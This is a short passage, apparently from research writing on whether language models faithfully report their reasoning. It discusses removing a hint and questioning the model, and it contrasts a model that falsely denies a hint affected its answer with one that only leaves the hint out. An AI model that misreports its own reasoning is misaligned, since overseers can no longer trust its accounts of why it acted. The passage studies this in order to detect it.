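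Removing the hint does not always separate these possibilities. If the model picks C without the hint, the hint made a difference, but perhaps by leading the model to an argument for B that it then relied on. The researchers could also ask the model whether the hint affected its answer. If the model denies that it did, it has made a false claim about itself, which could be a confabulation or a lie, whereas a model that was never asked and didn't mention the hint has only left something out.
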